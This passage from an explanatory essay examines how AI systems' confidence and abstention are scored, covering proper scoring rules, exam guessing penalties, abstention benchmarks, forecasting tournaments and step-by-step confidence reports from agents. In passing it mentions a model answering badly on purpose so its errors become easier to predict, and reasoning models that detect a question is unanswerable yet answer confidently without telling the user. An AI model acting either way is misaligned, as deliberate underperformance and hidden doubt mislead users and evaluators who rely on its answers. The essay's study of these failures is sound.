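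Llama's score of 0.024 after recalibration is still very low. It would have scored 0.020 if it had stated its overall accuracy of 19.4% for every answer, as Model B does. Recalibration removed the harm from Llama's overconfidence, but its recalibrated confidences helped users hardly more than that single average would.

Wu and colleagues also tried weights proportional to t and to t², which put more emphasis on high thresholds. With the steeper weights, GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 0.45 to 0.33. Of the three models they tested this way, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, Grok-3 second and GPT-4o third under all three weightings on all three tests. No reversal like that of Models B and D occurred in this small comparison, which included no weighting that favors low thresholds.

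### BAS as a proper scoring rule

BAS is a proper scoring rule by Wu and colleagues' own theorem, although they write that it "differs structurally" from proper scoring rules such as log loss. They prove that only an honest report maximizes expected BAS, and that the same holds for any weighting that is positive almost everywhere. (At p = 1 the score keeps rising as confidence approaches 1.) BAS also equals accuracy minus a loss of 1 − s for a right answer and −s − ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. That loss is strictly proper, so BAS has the same form as accuracy minus the Brier score.

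The paper acknowledges that BAS is proper but distinguishes it from the Brier score and log loss by its asymmetry. In one of its examples, two models each answer two questions and get one right. The first states 99.9% confidence both times and the second states 0.1% both times. The Brier score and log loss give both models the same score, but BAS gives the first −2.45 and the second 0.0005. Under BAS, a confident error scores much worse than a correct answer given with low confidence.

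Asymmetric proper rules are not new, however. *Evaluating Probabilities*, an earlier paper from the journal *Management Science*, developed a family of them and applied one to forecasts of rain and snow. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, described another family, with weights

$$w(t) = t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}.$$

Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and α = β = 0 gives log loss. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the weight for BAS, so its loss belongs to the same family.

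Every proper scoring rule is a mixture of losses from yes-or-no decisions, so the Brier score and log loss can be derived from decisions, although Wu and colleagues credit only BAS with such a derivation in their comparison of metrics. Wu and colleagues add a particular weighting, which they justify on the grounds that cautious mistakes are often preferable to confident ones. In their data, BAS and log loss were highly correlated because the models were so rarely underconfident that BAS's lighter penalty for underconfidence made little difference.

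### Rankings of human forecasters

Researchers have often found that the choice of proper rule makes little difference. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers suspected that this was because those researchers had compared only a few popular rules. Merkle and Steyvers used the family of rules with parameters α and β to rank ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events.

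Even the two best-known rules, the Brier score and log loss, produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One forecaster who favored extreme probabilities came third on the Brier score and last on log loss. With α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasizes high probabilities, the forecaster in sixth place on the Brier score came first. The sample was small, with ten forecasters and 21 events, and some of the Brier scores were almost tied.

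A larger comparison of 624 forecasters tested the familiar finding that the average forecast beats most individuals. The average forecast beat 519 individuals on the Brier score, but only 333 under a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which mainly penalizes low probabilities for events that do happen. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but this counted for little under that rule.

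Merkle and Steyvers found that when they fixed the relative penalty for the two kinds of error, c = α/(α + β), at a value between about 0.2 and 0.8, the choice of scoring rule usually made little difference to their results. Most of the disagreement between rules came from changing c, especially towards the extremes. BAS is at one extreme, with c = 1. An evaluator defending a ranking should therefore start by justifying the choice of c.

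### Penalties in examinations

Examiners have argued about these choices for much longer than AI researchers have. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, wrote in 1965 that partial knowledge exists and that detecting it is necessary and feasible. A student who can rule out three of five options knows more than one who can rule out two, yet both may tick the same box. An examiner can tell them apart by asking for a probability for each option and marking the answers with a proper scoring rule. Some courses in decision analysis use such exams, and *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) recommends them as a way of teaching the subject.

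Most exams that try to discourage guessing use formula scoring, which deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. According to Sewell's *Should I guess?* (2017), the practice is almost 100 years old. The fraction is usually 1/(k − 1) for a question with k options, so that a blind guess has an expected score of 0, the same as a blank. Frary explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that examiners tell students to leave a question blank only if they cannot rule out any option.

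This penalty corresponds to a threshold of 1/k. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point and the threshold is 0.2. The most likely of five options always has a probability of at least 0.2, so a student who wants the highest expected score never has a reason to leave a blank. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) draws this conclusion from the formula. Students who do leave blanks must do so for some other reason, such as dislike of risk, a misjudgment of what they know or obedience to the instructions, so two students with equal knowledge can get different scores.

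This led Budescu and Bar-Hillel to recommend counting only right answers, because every test-taker then has the same simple reason to answer every question. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali went further and described some of the testing profession's methods for dealing with guesses as a case study in irrationality.

Evidence from Turkey's university entrance exam suggests that penalties for wrong answers slightly disadvantage risk-averse candidates but improve selection. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2022) found that women and high-ability candidates were significantly more averse to risk than others, which lowers their expected scores when there is a penalty. According to a summary of the research on VoxEU, candidates needed a 0.26 to 0.27 probability of being right before they would answer, although a quarter-point penalty justifies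 answering at 0.2. The groups' thresholds were so close that few answers fell between them, and the effect on scores was slight. Penalties also reduced the noise from guessing. Raising the deduction from 0.25 points to 1 improved the selection of students about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 questions to 70.

Both sides of this argument treat the penalty as a tool for measuring knowledge. The Paris School of Economics paper *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* explicitly looks for the mark for a blank that gives the most accurate estimate of ability. In its simulations, exams that counted only right answers or used formula scoring needed 30% more questions on average to match the best rule's accuracy.

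Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, which is the grading method that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations. The two positions are compatible because the scores serve different purposes. An examiner can encourage students to guess without harming anyone, since no one relies on their wrong answers. But users rely on an AI system's wrong answers, and training a model to do well on a test also affects how it responds to those users. An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's knowledge can follow Budescu and Bar-Hillel and require an answer to every question.

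### Caution and knowledge in AI systems

AI abstention rates have a similar confound, though nothing suggests that a language model dislikes losses as a person does. A model's training and its prompt can set the confidence below which it abstains, so two models with the same knowledge can have different thresholds, like the copies of Model A. The gap between their scores then does not reflect a difference in knowledge.

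Several experiments show that prompt wording can easily change how readily a model abstains. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) let Qwen 2.5 7B withdraw its answers to a test of visual contrast. The model kept nearly all of them under permissive prompts and withdrew nearly all under strict ones, so the researchers had to look for intermediate wording to get results they could analyze. Moon found that adding one line to the prompt had a comparable effect, and concludes that abstention can result from the prompt as well as from genuine uncertainty.

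The abstention rate depends on more than the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared abstention with and without a warning that some questions had no correct answer. In all sixteen combinations of model and question set, the models declined a larger share of the questions they had previously got wrong than of those they had got right. The overall rate and the size of that difference varied with the model and the wording. Under both prompts, refusals therefore gave some information about what the models knew, but the abstention rate alone was not enough to recover it.

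Research on exams also gives reason to doubt that penalties and credits are interchangeable. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* proves that the two rules are equivalent only for students who are neutral towards risk, and shows how to adjust them to restore equivalence for other students. The way an exam describes its rule can also matter. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* found this in three experiments that asked people how certain they would need to be before answering. The language models in *I-CALM* departed from the theory in a similar way, reacting more to a credit than to a penalty, though possibly for different reasons.

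Examiners treat a student's caution as a nuisance because it distorts the measurement of knowledge, but for someone choosing a chatbot, caution is part of the behavior being evaluated. An evaluator can separate knowledge from caution by requiring answers on one run and allowing abstentions on another, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA.

### Who should set the penalty

Users have the best claim to set the penalty, since they suffer the consequences of errors. Merkle and Steyvers make the same point about forecasts, where the relevant losses are the decision maker's and not the forecaster's. But they also note that these losses are difficult or impossible to specify when many people use the same forecast for different decisions. If a lender uses a forecast of whether a student will default, the lender loses most from missed defaults, while the student loses most from being wrongly predicted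 to default. A public benchmark has the same difficulty, with many more kinds of user.

Developers can set a sensible penalty for a product with a single use, but they are badly placed to set one for a comparison with their competitors. If the developers of Model B and Model D each chose a strictly proper scoring rule after seeing the results, both could truthfully report that their model beat the other. Requiring a proper rule doesn't prevent this because, as Merkle and Steyvers put it, proper rules encourage honesty in the forecaster but "place much less constraint on the individual who chooses the scoring rule".

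Evaluators who want to publish a single ranking have to choose an error penalty. They can at least fix the weights and any cap on confidence before the test and explain which users the weights represent. A one-for-one penalty is easier to explain than BAS or the Brier score, but it represents only users with a threshold of 0.5. Model D would rank well ahead of Model B, and readers would not see that the order changes for more cautious users.

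Evaluators can also publish the score at each threshold, as Ehm and colleagues recommend. If two systems' curves cross, the most useful figure is the penalty at which they cross, which is 9 points for Models B and D.

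## Whether "I don't know" says more than a low probability

An error penalty determines how sure a system should be before it answers, which treats doubt about the answer as the only reason to abstain. But a system may also decline because the question makes no sense, or because it should not help with the request even though it knows the answer. If a low chance of being right were the only reason to decline, a probability would give the user all the information that an abstention does, and a proper scoring rule could grade that probability.

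### Reasons not to answer

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the fact | A little-known person's birthday | "I don't know", or a guess with its probability |
| The premise is false | The year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize | He won only one |
| The question is ambiguous | What is on the white cabinet, in a room with several | Which cabinet do you mean? |
| Nobody can know | What Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday | No record survives |
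| Policy forbids an answer | How to make a nerve agent | A refusal |

A low probability gives users all the information they need about a guess at the birthday. It is also correct for any guess about Caesar's meal, but users can't tell from it that they should stop looking.

On the Einstein question, two systems can give every year a low probability for different reasons. One might assign a high probability to his having won two prizes but be unable to identify the year of the second prize, while the other assigns 95% to his having won only one. Only the latter can correct the user's mistake. The evaluator can capture this difference by accepting "he won only one" as an answer, to which the latter system would assign 95% confidence.

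Denying a premise can also be a guess. A system might deny that a product exists because the product was released after the system's training ended. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before they answer, counts a reply as a correct abstention only if it admits to missing knowledge without denying the premise. On answerable questions, it counts a denial as a wrong answer. This is consistent with treating a denial as an answer with its own probability and its own penalty for error.

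A single probability leaves out more when the question is ambiguous. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which covers robots that answer questions about their surroundings, gives the example of a question that could refer to either of two white cabinets. A robot that can see both cabinets and what is on each has about a 50% chance of being right if it picks one at random. Reporting 50% would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that asking the user which cabinet they mean would raise the chance to nearly 100%.

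Model A could be in the same position. Suppose 20 of its 50 hard questions are each about one of five people who share a name, and it can answer correctly for any of the five. Choosing a person at random gives it a 0.2 chance of being right, so its stated confidence is honest. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores 40 points on the whole test by declining the hard questions. If it asked which person the user meant, it could earn another 20 points, minus a deduction for the inconvenience to the user. Its Brier score would be 0.125 whether or not it could detect the ambiguity.

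Policy refusals don't indicate how likely the system is to be right. A system may decline to describe a nerve agent because its description would be accurate. If the reward for a right answer is negative, abstaining is better than answering at any level of confidence.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models recognize questions they should not answer directly. Its questions come from 17 existing datasets, selected from 82, and three new ones made by deleting the information before the final question in standard mathematics and science tests. More than 35,000 of the questions are unanswerable, and the benchmark also includes answerable ones for comparison.

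The questions fall into six overlapping groups: unknown answers, false premises, events after the model's training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. The benchmark is about uncertainty, so it mostly leaves out refusals on policy grounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, warning about uncertainty or pointing out the flaw in the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labeled. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by declining every question, but when the tested models abstained, the question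 generally called for it.

The 2025 models' abstention recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a medical set. The largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) was hardly better on average than the 8-billion version. More accurate models abstained more reliably on mathematics problems with missing information, but less reliably on questions whose answers had changed since their training. How well a model abstains on one kind of question is therefore a poor predictor of how well it abstains on another.

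Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the judge was checked on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

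The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to tell the user. In these cases, a probability taken from a model's internals might warn users better than the model's reply.

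Measurements of models' activations also suggest that some abstentions convey only a low chance of being right. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used trivia questions to find an activation pattern that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. The pattern pointed more strongly to a wrong answer on questions where the models replied "I don't know" than on questions they answered incorrectly. This may be partly because the researchers counted "I don't know" as wrong when they looked for the pattern.

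This kind of confidence can fail on the dog question. A model that assumes, without saying so, that the dog weighs 10 kilograms will calculate a dose of 50 mg and may be almost certain of its arithmetic. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that failures to abstain generally have this form, in which the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. Its confidence can then be accurate for the question it answered but misleading for the user.

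### Results from 2026

Later tests found the same weakness in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, using 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set of mathematics problems. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering overall, though that result came from only four of the six pairs.

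The reasoning models detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Training can therefore reverse at least part of the loss of abstention in reasoning models.

Results for the newest commercial models are mixed. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They also gave the models a second version of each question that replaced the right option with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. The last column of the table is estimated from the published results.

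| | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Given answers that were right, right option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically significant for just two, Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra was nearly always right when it chose an answer from a list that contained the right one. When the right one was missing, it chose a wrong option on about 26% of the questions, so it may often have picked the most plausible option without independently knowing the answer. No expert in the field had checked the questions,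 and the study used a single prompt.

The format of a test also affects how often models answer unanswerable questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers deleted the right option and told eleven models that they could decline to choose any of the others. The models still chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the fewest unanswerable questions on all six of the paper's benchmarks, at rates from 17% to 54%, but it answered about 90% of the unanswerable questions in the Arctic test.

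A system can easily express that the right answer is missing from the four options by giving each option a low probability. If its probabilities for the four options have to add up to 100%, it needs a fifth outcome, "none of these".

### Scoring "I don't know" as an answer

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that treats "I don't know" as one of the options over which a model spreads its probability. The Distributional Correctness Score is

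$$\text{DCS} = (l_c\,p_c - l_w\,P_W)(1 - p_{\text{IDK}}).$$

Here p_c is the probability on the right answer, P_W the total on all the wrong answers, and p_IDK the probability on "I don't know". The evaluator chooses l_c and l_w, which set the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. Both are 1 by default. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the default score simplifies to

$$\text{DCS} = p_c^2 - P_W^2.$$

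Burns illustrates it with two models that are equally confident in the right answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt mostly on wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.188 |
| Doubt mostly on "I don't know" | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.116 |

Shifting probability from wrong answers to "I don't know" always raises the score, which is Burns's aim. But the score does not reward honest reporting. Suppose a model believes that its favorite answer has probability b of being right. For any given probability d on "I don't know", its best strategy is to put all the rest on that answer, which gives an expected score of

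$$(1-d)^2(2b-1).$$

The best choice is d = 0 (claiming certainty) if b is above 0.5, and d = 1 (putting everything on "I don't know") if b is below 0.5. If a model assigns four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its expected score is 0.04 for reporting those probabilities and 0.40 for claiming certainty in the first option. A model that maximizes this score would therefore report only whether its confidence is above 0.5.

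Burns says the score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, because a factual question has a fixed answer and a model therefore has no true frequency to report. But 50% is still a sensible probability for heads after a coin has landed unseen under a cup. An evaluator can also check a model's calibration on questions with fixed answers by counting how many it gets right.

Burns tested six open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. The best score was 0.19, for a model with 68% accuracy on the same benchmark. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. Burns takes this as a sign of systematic overconfidence, but a negative score is weak evidence of that. A model that cannot tell which of four options is right, and so assigns 25% to each, scores −0.50.

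An ordinary probability can also capture much of the difference between Burns's two models. If the 39% on "I don't know" is the chance that the model declines, then when it does answer, the right answer has a probability of 40/61, or 66%, compared with 40% for the other model. The squared errors on this question would be 0.12 and 0.36, which favors the same model as Burns's score does.

### A fair coin and plain ignorance

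A system can be 50% confident about the flip of a fair coin or about which of two unfamiliar lakes is deeper. The Brier score and the rule for deciding whether to answer both treat these cases alike. But a system with a search tool should treat them differently. If it needs to be 75% sure before answering, it should decline to predict the coin flip, but it could look up the lakes and probably answer correctly.

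Some philosophers argue that suspending judgment differs from having any particular degree of confidence. In *Suspended judgment*, Jane Friedman argues that it is, or at least involves, an attitude in its own right, not just the absence of belief. She later developed this into the view that suspending judgment is an attitude toward a question. Other philosophers disagree, including some who consider it a kind of belief.

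A lottery shows why suspending judgment may not be the same as assigning a middling probability. Someone who holds one of a thousand tickets can be 99.9% sure of losing and still withhold judgment until the draw. A supporter of proper scoring can explain this by setting the threshold for assertion above 99.9%. That accounts for why the person doesn't assert that the ticket will lose, but it doesn't settle the person's state of mind.

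A range of probabilities can also represent ignorance. The coin would still get exactly 50%, while the question about the lakes might get 20% to 80%. Rewarding honest reports of such ranges is difficult. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012) that no scoring rule that gives a single real number can be strictly proper for these forecasts.

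Under the ordinary Brier score, a forecaster who thinks the chance lies somewhere between 20% and 80% and wants to limit the worst expected penalty will report 50%. That report has an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever the true chance is, while a report of 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.32 if the true chance were 20%. The forecaster would also report 50% for the coin, so the report does not show the range.

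In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two popular ideas conflict. The first is that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth, and the second is that rational beliefs may be imprecise. One could give up the second idea and conclude that the ranges are at fault, but the theorem alone doesn't determine which idea to give up.

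*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) offers a way around the result. As with open rubrics, the person who will use the forecast first tells the forecaster how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. A proper scoring rule that varies this method at random can then reward an honest range.

In everyday conversation, words may be enough to express uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that vague wording can be an advantage when no precise probability is available. For example, "I have no idea" may tell a user more about the lakes than "50%".

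### The decision still has to be made

Supporters of proper scoring reply that a system with a range of probabilities must still choose whether to answer. Suppose the threshold for answering is 40%, so an error loses two thirds of a point. A system that averages its range of 20% to 80% will answer the question about the lakes, while one that uses the low end of the range will decline. The first acts as if it had a single probability above 40%, and the second as if it had one below.

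An evaluator can also compare the approaches over many such questions. The range may explain why the cautious system abstains, but whether abstaining scores better depends on how often the answers would have been right. If half are right, answering 100 questions earns 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 points, which the cautious system misses by abstaining. If only 30% are right, answering loses 16.7 points, so abstaining scores better.

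The lakes still differ from the coin because a search could improve the answer about the lakes, but the system can forecast that too. Before searching, it could state its chance of being right now and its chance of being right after a search. These might be 50% and 95% for the lakes, and 50% and 50% for the coin. An evaluator can check both outcomes, so a proper scoring rule can grade both forecasts.

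The same approach works for flawed questions. A system could report separate probabilities that the question is ambiguous, that its premise is false and that nobody knows the answer, along with the probability that its own answer is right. For Model A's 20 questions about people with the same name, a high probability of ambiguity would show that it should ask for clarification. If the payoffs depend only on these outcomes and the system reports a probability for each combination of them, those probabilities are enough to choose the best reply. A proper scoring rule can then again account for every decision that someone might base on them.

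Evaluations differ in how finely they separate the possible replies. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the same partial reward for any safe fallback, whether it abstains, undoes its changes or hands the task to another model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also counts a refusal and a request for clarification as the same outcome. By contrast, a test prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when information is missing and "False premise" when an assumption is wrong. *PassiveQA* (2026) makes a finer distinction between topics absent from a system's sources and gaps that the user could not fill by clarifying the question.

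Finer categories need reliable labels, but graders may disagree about whether a question is ambiguous or merely short, and an ambiguous question can also have a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that their six groups overlap and don't cover every case. A system that correctly reports a problem the evaluator didn't list would get no credit.

Policy refusals would need a different kind of test even if the labels were perfect. More probabilities could describe the likely consequences of an answer, but someone still has to decide which are unacceptable. A benchmark that records a policy refusal as an ordinary abstention makes a model that knows the answer look the same as one that doesn't.

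## Forecasts and long agent tasks

Forecasting is the most favorable setting for a proper scoring rule, for three reasons. Users want a probability, because nobody knows for certain whether, for example, a central bank will cut interest rates next month, and "I don't know" would be accurate but useless. The forecaster can't change the event, whereas a language model that rates its own answers can make its errors easier to predict by answering badly on purpose. All competitors can also forecast the same event. Long tasks that an AI agent carries out in many steps are a less favorable setting, because the agent's own actions help determine whether it succeeds.

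### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model had to answer yes or no and then state the probability of "yes". Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results describe the models available in late 2025.

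| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Answered "no" | Put "yes" below 50% | Brier score, reinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 | about 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 | about 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 228 | 117 | about 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 | about 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 | about 0.22 |

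About 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who always said 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. Nel reports that only Claude did better than this. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, because GPT-5.2 reasoned the longest and had the worst calibration.

The published counts suggest another explanation. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but only once put the probability of "yes" below 50%. It probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a confident, correct "no" counted in the Brier score as a confident, wrong "yes". Nel's other figures fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 stated a probability above 90%, "yes" came true only about a third of the time, yet the model's answers were wrong only 28% of the time.

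The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the Brier scores, calculated from the published averages. They assume that each number refers to the model's own answer, with numbers below 50% subtracted from 100%. On this assumption, Claude's lead over DeepSeek almost disappears, and three models beat the constant forecast, though Kimi-K2 barely does. The models still look overconfident. For example, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80%, but its accuracy was 65%.

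A strictly proper scoring rule cannot correct the mismatch when a forecaster and an evaluator take the same probability to refer to different events. Evaluators could detect the mismatch here only because the models also had to answer yes or no.

### Standings in 2026

Specialized systems that search the news and combine several models now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly runs tournaments between bots and people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in summer 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence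 now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, and other AIs came second and fifth.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform starts from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Peer score then compares forecasters on the same question. For forecaster i among n, on a yes-or-no question, it is

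$$100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln p_j\right),$$

where p is the probability each gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 60% when every rival gave it 50% earns 18 points. Metaculus keeps probabilities on such questions between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a single confident error is expensive but not infinitely so.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score instead, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and converted to a scale on which higher is better:

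$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}}).$$

On the half of the benchmark's questions that come from prediction markets, a Cassi AI system scored 76.6 in August 2026, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Superforecasters, people who did outstandingly well in earlier tournaments, scored 75.6. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had described the July results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute planned to collect new ones in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that people and machines answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes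 less reliable over time.

The square root also affects incentives. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, claimed that the Brier Index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction and added that the ranking does not change. Over hundreds of questions, luck moves the average Brier score so little that exaggeration gives almost no advantage.

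### Skipped questions

Model A's 100 answers can represent forecasts of 100 events, half with a 0.9 chance of happening and half with a 0.2 chance. Its Brier score is 0.125. If it can choose its questions and forecasts only the events with a 0.9 chance, its score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The improvement comes from skipping the events that are harder to predict rather than from better forecasts.

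Requiring an answer to every question removes this opportunity, but replies can still go missing. Nel's results for Kimi-K2 cover only 292 of the 300 questions. Kimi-K2 and GPT-5.2 both got 196 right, but Kimi-K2 ranks higher on accuracy because Nel divided its total by 292 instead of 300. If the eight missing answers had counted as wrong, Kimi-K2 would have fallen from second place to a tie for third.

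ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and fills in 50% for the rest, so the Brier penalty on a skipped question is always 0.25. Model A would score (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 by skipping the second half, which is worse than forecasting everything. A calibrated forecaster cannot expect to gain by skipping, because the expected penalty for an honest forecast, p(1 − p), is never above 0.25. The coverage requirement is still necessary because an overconfident forecaster can gain. Model C would improve its score from 0.41 to 0.25 if it could skip every question.

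Metaculus scores a skipped question as 0 and ranks forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores. In the spring 2026 tournament, two bots had average scores that would have put them in the top five, but they forecast only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions and finished 21st and 41st. Metaculus says that such bots may have been lucky on a few questions, and that ranking by sums encourages them to forecast more.

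Skipping a question scores zero, like abstaining on a test with an error penalty, but the threshold for taking part depends on the rivals. A forecaster gains by taking part only if it expects to score above the others' average. If every rival forecast as well as Model A, Model B would lose about 28 points per question by saying 55% each time, even though it is perfectly calibrated, so it would do better to skip.

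Sums also combine skill with participation. In the spring tournament, the fifth-placed bot averaged 18.3 and the third-placed bot 16.9, but the fifth-placed bot had forecast fewer questions, about 228 against 296. Readers need the coverage to see why ranking by average differs from ranking by sum.

A third kind of comparison measures forecasters against a fixed reference instead of against each other. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the squared error of the forecast. Dominus tested 527 entries against that price and found 442 detectably worse. None was detectably better after a correction for the number of tests. The forecasters could see an earlier price in their instructions, and copying it would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard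 scored no higher. A good score can therefore reflect information that the evaluator supplied, and a proper scoring rule does not separate that information from what the forecaster added.

### A probability at every step

An agent that books a trip or repairs software may look likely to succeed at first, then hit an obstacle and recover. A confidence estimate given only at the end would come too late for a user who wanted to intervene. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore asks agents to state at every step the probability that the whole task will succeed. The paper argues that asking whether the current step is correct would be less useful, since a long task usually has many valid paths.

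Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a way to grade these reports. Let F_t be the probability of success that the agent states at step t, and let Y be 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Trajectory Proper Score is

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t,Y),$$

where S is a strictly proper rule for a single probability and the weights w_t are positive. By default the weights decline steadily from the first step to the last, because early misjudgments can affect everything that follows.

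The honest report at step t is the probability of success given everything that has happened so far. One could estimate it by restarting the agent many times from the same point and taking the fraction of runs that succeed. At each step, the agent gets its best expected score under S by reporting this probability. Adding the step scores with positive weights preserves that property, so the agent gets the best expected total only by reporting honestly at every step. This holds even though all the reports concern the same outcome and depend on one another.

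Suppose Model A works as an agent on 100 tasks, half easy and half hard. At the start, nothing distinguishes the easy tasks from the hard ones, so its chance of success is 0.55. The first step reveals the difficulty, and the chance becomes 0.9 for an easy task or 0.2 for a hard one. With two steps, the default weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The table uses squared error for S and compares the total with three simpler measures from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which reduce each run to its last, average or lowest confidence and then take the Brier score. Lower scores are better.

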